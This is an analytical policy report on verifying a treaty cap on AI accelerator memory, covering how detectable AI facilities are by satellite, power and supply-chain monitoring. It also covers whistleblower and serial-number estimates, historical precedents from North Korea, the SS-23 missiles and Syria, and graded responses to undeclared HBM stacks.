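In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size at which searchers would start to miss AI facilities. They measured size by computing speed, in H100-equivalents. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array beside a small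 building stands out in satellite images.

Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets can cool a facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits entirely in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If the owner is hiding them, searchers could not completely rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

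The threshold rests on one open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested an automated data-centre classifier. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. If the true chance of detecting a facility below 10 MW were 50%, the classifier would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The four facilities ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, and the test included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

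Scher and colleagues rated methods for detecting clusters of different sizes, separately for domestic authorities and for foreign verification. These ratings are judgements, not test results. The table shows the foreign verification ratings, and its last column is an inference about loose memory.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | Use against loose stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful | None |
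| Power monitoring | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful | None |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Shows that stacks exist, but seldom where |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Only at the right address |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Some |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some, once the owner tries to sell |
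| Whistleblower programmes | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some |

According to both papers, satellite detection should work at 10,000 H100-equivalents and become unreliable at 1,000. They disagree about power monitoring. Scher and colleagues rate it as very useful at 10,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the load alone does not identify an AI facility. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can have similar loads. Their objection seems right if inspectors rely only on electricity records, but an unusual load is still a good reason to visit a building.

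The threshold is high when expressed in memory. At 80 GB each, 10,000 H100s have 800,000 GB, as much as 50,000 HBM2E stacks of 16 GB, or about 0.4% of the 13 million total. Those stacks would equip 6,250 910Cs, which would match only about 4,900 H100s in computing speed. Matching 10,000 H100s in speed would take about 100,000 stacks, or 0.8% of the total. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment and don't directly measure memory or speed. A less efficient accelerator would need more cooling for the same amount of memory.

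A million undeclared stacks would hold as much memory as 200,000 H100s, or 20 facilities at the threshold. An owner who used the whole reserve in one place would face a considerable risk of discovery. Inspectors could much more easily miss a small part of the reserve in use, and satellites would not help them find the rest in storage.

### Other signs and their false alarms

Owners may lawfully keep using declared stock, so old memory in a new accelerator is not suspicious by itself. Many 910Cs made after the baseline would contain HBM2E from 2023 or 2024. Inspectors should look for a stack whose identity code matches no entry in the declaration, or for new 910Cs from a company that has reported using up its HBM2E. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a wrongly copied serial number or a stack that a technician moved from an older package during a repair. The stack may also have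 been smuggled in after the data date, which would violate the agreement but would not make the baseline false.

Inspectors can also use production figures to detect undeclared stacks without reading codes. Suppose a company declares 400,000 loose stacks and lawfully acquires 100,000 more over the next two years. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the company can build at most 62,500 of them, even if it ruins no stacks in packaging. If inspectors trace 70,000 new 910Cs to the company, at least 60,000 stacks came from somewhere else. If packaging ruined 20% of the stacks, that number would be 200,000.

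Inspectors may see only a few of the finished units. If the maker numbers them consecutively from 1, they can estimate total output as:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

Here k is the number of randomly chosen units they have seen, and m is the highest serial number among them. If they have seen 20 units and the highest number is 66,000, the estimate is about 69,300. Apparent excess output would be a false alarm if the maker had skipped a block of numbers or given repaired units new ones. Packages that were half finished on the data date, or a version of the product with different memory, could also explain it.

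Brokers may reveal a hidden stock by offering it for sale. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring chip repair shops, smuggling networks and informal resellers, and domestic police could pose as buyers. An offer of 5,000 loose HBM2E stacks would deserve attention, but the stacks might be dead, salvaged from old Nvidia accelerators, or already declared and being sold without the owner reporting the transfer. Several brokers may advertise the same batch, so adding up their offers would overstate the amount.

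The usefulness of whistleblowers depends largely on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting in a year, the chance of at least one report within t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

With q at 1%, a secret known to five warehouse staff would have only a 22% chance of coming out within five years. If the owner started packaging the memory and 200 people knew, the chance would be 87% within one year. These figures only illustrate the effect of group size, because they assume that people decide independently, which is unrealistic for colleagues who all fear the same employer. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help foreign inspectors more than domestic authorities, since foreign inspectors have few other sources inside the country. False reports could come from competitors, or from employees who saw a batch and did not know it had been declared.

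A challenge inspection can test such a report if it includes an address. Any stacks the inspectors find may be declared stock in transit, so their presence alone doesn't prove a violation. An empty room proves even less, since the report may have been wrong or the owner may have moved the stacks. Each fruitless visit also exposes a company's premises and gives its government an argument against the next one. Before using up a visit, inspectors should therefore look for a second piece of evidence from an independent source, since a broker's offer and an employee's report might both go back to one rumour.

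### North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the government submitted its initial report on nuclear material on 4 May. According to the IAEA, inspections to test whether the report was correct and complete began that month. Among other checks, inspectors took samples at a nearly finished reprocessing plant, a facility for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

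North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, usually given as about 90 grams. If its account had been true, the plutonium should have matched the waste. According to an IAEA fact sheet, it did not, and the agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had left some plutonium out of its declaration.

Inspectors discovered the discrepancy within months but could not resolve it. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement*, a report to its member states, still had a section on the inconsistencies in North Korea's initial report.

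The inspectors knew the declaration was wrong without finding the missing plutonium, because a declared plant had traces of undeclared work. A packaging plant might similarly have ruined packages or test logs from memory that its owner never declared. This evidence would appear only after the owner began to use the hidden stock, because a stack still in its box has not gone through packaging.

### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

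According to Hyde's *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), the Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23 missiles when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and 239 when the treaty took effect. In October 1989 it reported that it had destroyed them all.

On 7 March 1990, East Germany admitted that it had another 24 missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990) reports that a German newspaper had written about the missiles the week before. American satellites then found a launcher and a transporter but no missiles. Later that month, Soviet officials answered questions from Washington by confirming that they had sent missiles to Bulgaria, East Germany and Czechoslovakia (Roanoke Times, 1990).

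The number of transferred missiles was unclear for some time. The Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) gave 72 for Czechoslovakia alone, while in September Hyde relayed a figure of fewer than 50 for the whole region. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives 24 for each of the three countries, or 72 in all. Those 72 would be 23% of the 311 missiles now known from the declaration and the transfers combined.

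The missiles became known 27 months after the treaty was signed, and about four years after the transfers if the Arms Control Association's dates are right. Hyde was the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a critic of arms control, so he had a reason to stress the failure. But he was probably right that Washington would not have learned of the missiles if Eastern Europe's communist governments had survived.

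The Soviet Union denied any violation, because it had transferred the missiles before signing and the three recipients were not parties to the treaty. The United States accused it of bad faith but had no clear legal claim, and then had to persuade each government separately to destroy its missiles. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had a few in 1997, and according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, destroying the region's remaining missiles of this class took until 2002.

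To cover similar transfers of HBM, a party's declaration should also list the stacks that its companies sent abroad during a fixed period before the data date. Leaving those stacks out would then at least make the declaration false.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Its original declaration listed 41 facilities on 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs. In 2014 an international operation removed the declared chemicals from the country for destruction.

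The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. In 2023, nearly a decade after Syria joined, the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. At a Security Council meeting in 2025, a UN official reported 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. According to the UN record of the meeting, Syria had by then declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

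The OPCW had therefore known for years that something was wrong, but it found the weapons only after the government changed. Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

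In June 2026 Syria corrected its declaration, adding one production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions. ThePrint reports that Syria also disclosed a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The Syrian state news agency SANA reports in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة* that in early November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

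The first large find came more than 12 years after Syria joined the convention, and the count is still incomplete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible, partly because of Israeli air strikes. The foreign minister has also mentioned land mines, and records that Assad's government hid or destroyed.

In two of the three cases, outsiders learned the most after a government had fallen, which no agreement can plan for. The cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can study a hidden stock that stayed hidden. Memory stacks would be easier to hide than bombs and missiles, but most belong to companies. Staff change jobs, and a failed company's assets pass to new owners, so an old secret may come out sooner than it would in a military programme.

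### Responding to a find

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what should follow. A memory agreement would have to settle that before the first undeclared stack is found, because a government under suspicion will argue for the mildest interpretation. Hyde complained that American agencies had argued for the mildest interpretation of the SS-23s, and that they demanded stronger evidence when a finding would be politically awkward.

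Whatever the cause, newly found stacks should count toward the cap at once, and inspectors should seal them and compare their codes with the declaration. The consequences for the owner could then depend on who reported the stacks and why they were missing:

| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A plant finds 3,000 stacks that it left out by mistake and reports them within an agreed period | Amend the baseline, no penalty |
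| Late declaration | A company's new owners report 200,000 stacks that the old management hid | Amend the baseline, small penalty, check the company's other entries |
| Breach | Inspectors find 200,000 stacks in a storeroom that the owner had denied using | Remove the stacks, full penalty, wider inspections |

The number of undeclared stacks should influence the response but not decide it. A large packaging plant might lose track of 50,000 stacks by honest mistake, while 5,000 stacks with altered codes would be strong evidence of intent. If inspectors cannot tell whether the owner meant to deceive, they could still correct the total and visit more often, neither of which requires a finding of guilt.

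Late declarations need a lower penalty than breaches, or owners would have no reason to make them. With G, p and F again as the current value of the hidden memory, the chance of discovery and the penalty for a breach, and L as the penalty for declaring late, an owner who gives up the stacks does better by declaring if:

L < p × F − (1 − p) × G

Suppose the memory is worth 100 at first, the penalty for a breach is 300 and the chance of discovery is 20%. The right-hand side is then 60 − 80, or −20, so the owner would keep hiding the stock even if declaring late carried no penalty. If the memory later loses half its value, the right-hand side becomes 60 − 40, or 20, and the owner would gain by declaring if the penalty for declaring late were below 20. The agreement should therefore keep the lower penalty available for years, not just the first few months.

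Syria is a partial precedent. It regained its rights and privileges in the OPCW on 9 July 2026, weeks after it corrected its declaration. But the new government had not hidden the weapons itself, and it had cooperated for some time. A government that had concealed memory and then reported it under pressure would deserve less trust.

### Whether ageing makes a hidden reserve less important

If undeclared HBM2E took as long to find as the Syrian case did, it would be very old by then. If it were found after 27 months, as the SS-23s were, it might still be useful. If it were found between those two times, its importance would depend on how the rest of the world's memory had changed.

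Under a fixed cap measured in gigabytes, ageing does not reduce the reserve's share of memory capacity. A million hidden stacks of 16 GB would always equal 5.7% of a cap of 280 million GB. Their bandwidth as a share of the declared memory's would fall as the party switched to faster types, but a complete switch from HBM2E to standard HBM3 would lower it only from 5.7% to 4.3%. The share would fall much faster if the agreement regularly raised the cap to make room for new production.

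HBM2E also needs a suitable processor, which for Huawei means the 910C or a similar older design. Once foundries stop making dies for those products, an owner would have to use stored dies or restart production, which foundry monitors might notice. How well loose stacks survive storage is less certain. Their memory cells should hardly wear out without power, but years of exposure to air and moisture could damage the tiny solder contacts and increase packaging losses.

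Other changes could make old memory more valuable. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for dangerous AI capabilities. If the memory requirement fell as well, a reserve too small for those capabilities on the data date could be enough some years later. A strict cap would also make every undeclared stack more valuable to its owner, who would have no lawful way to get more. A hidden reserve could matter most if the agreement collapsed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters within that time, but the other parties could not make it surrender memory they didn't know about.

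Ageing therefore makes a hidden reserve much less important only if the cap leaves room for newer memory. Even then, the agreement should not set a date after which undeclared HBM2E no longer counts, because owners would only have to wait for that date. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for a review conference every three years. A memory agreement could use such a review to scale back searches for HBM2E once few working accelerators could use it.
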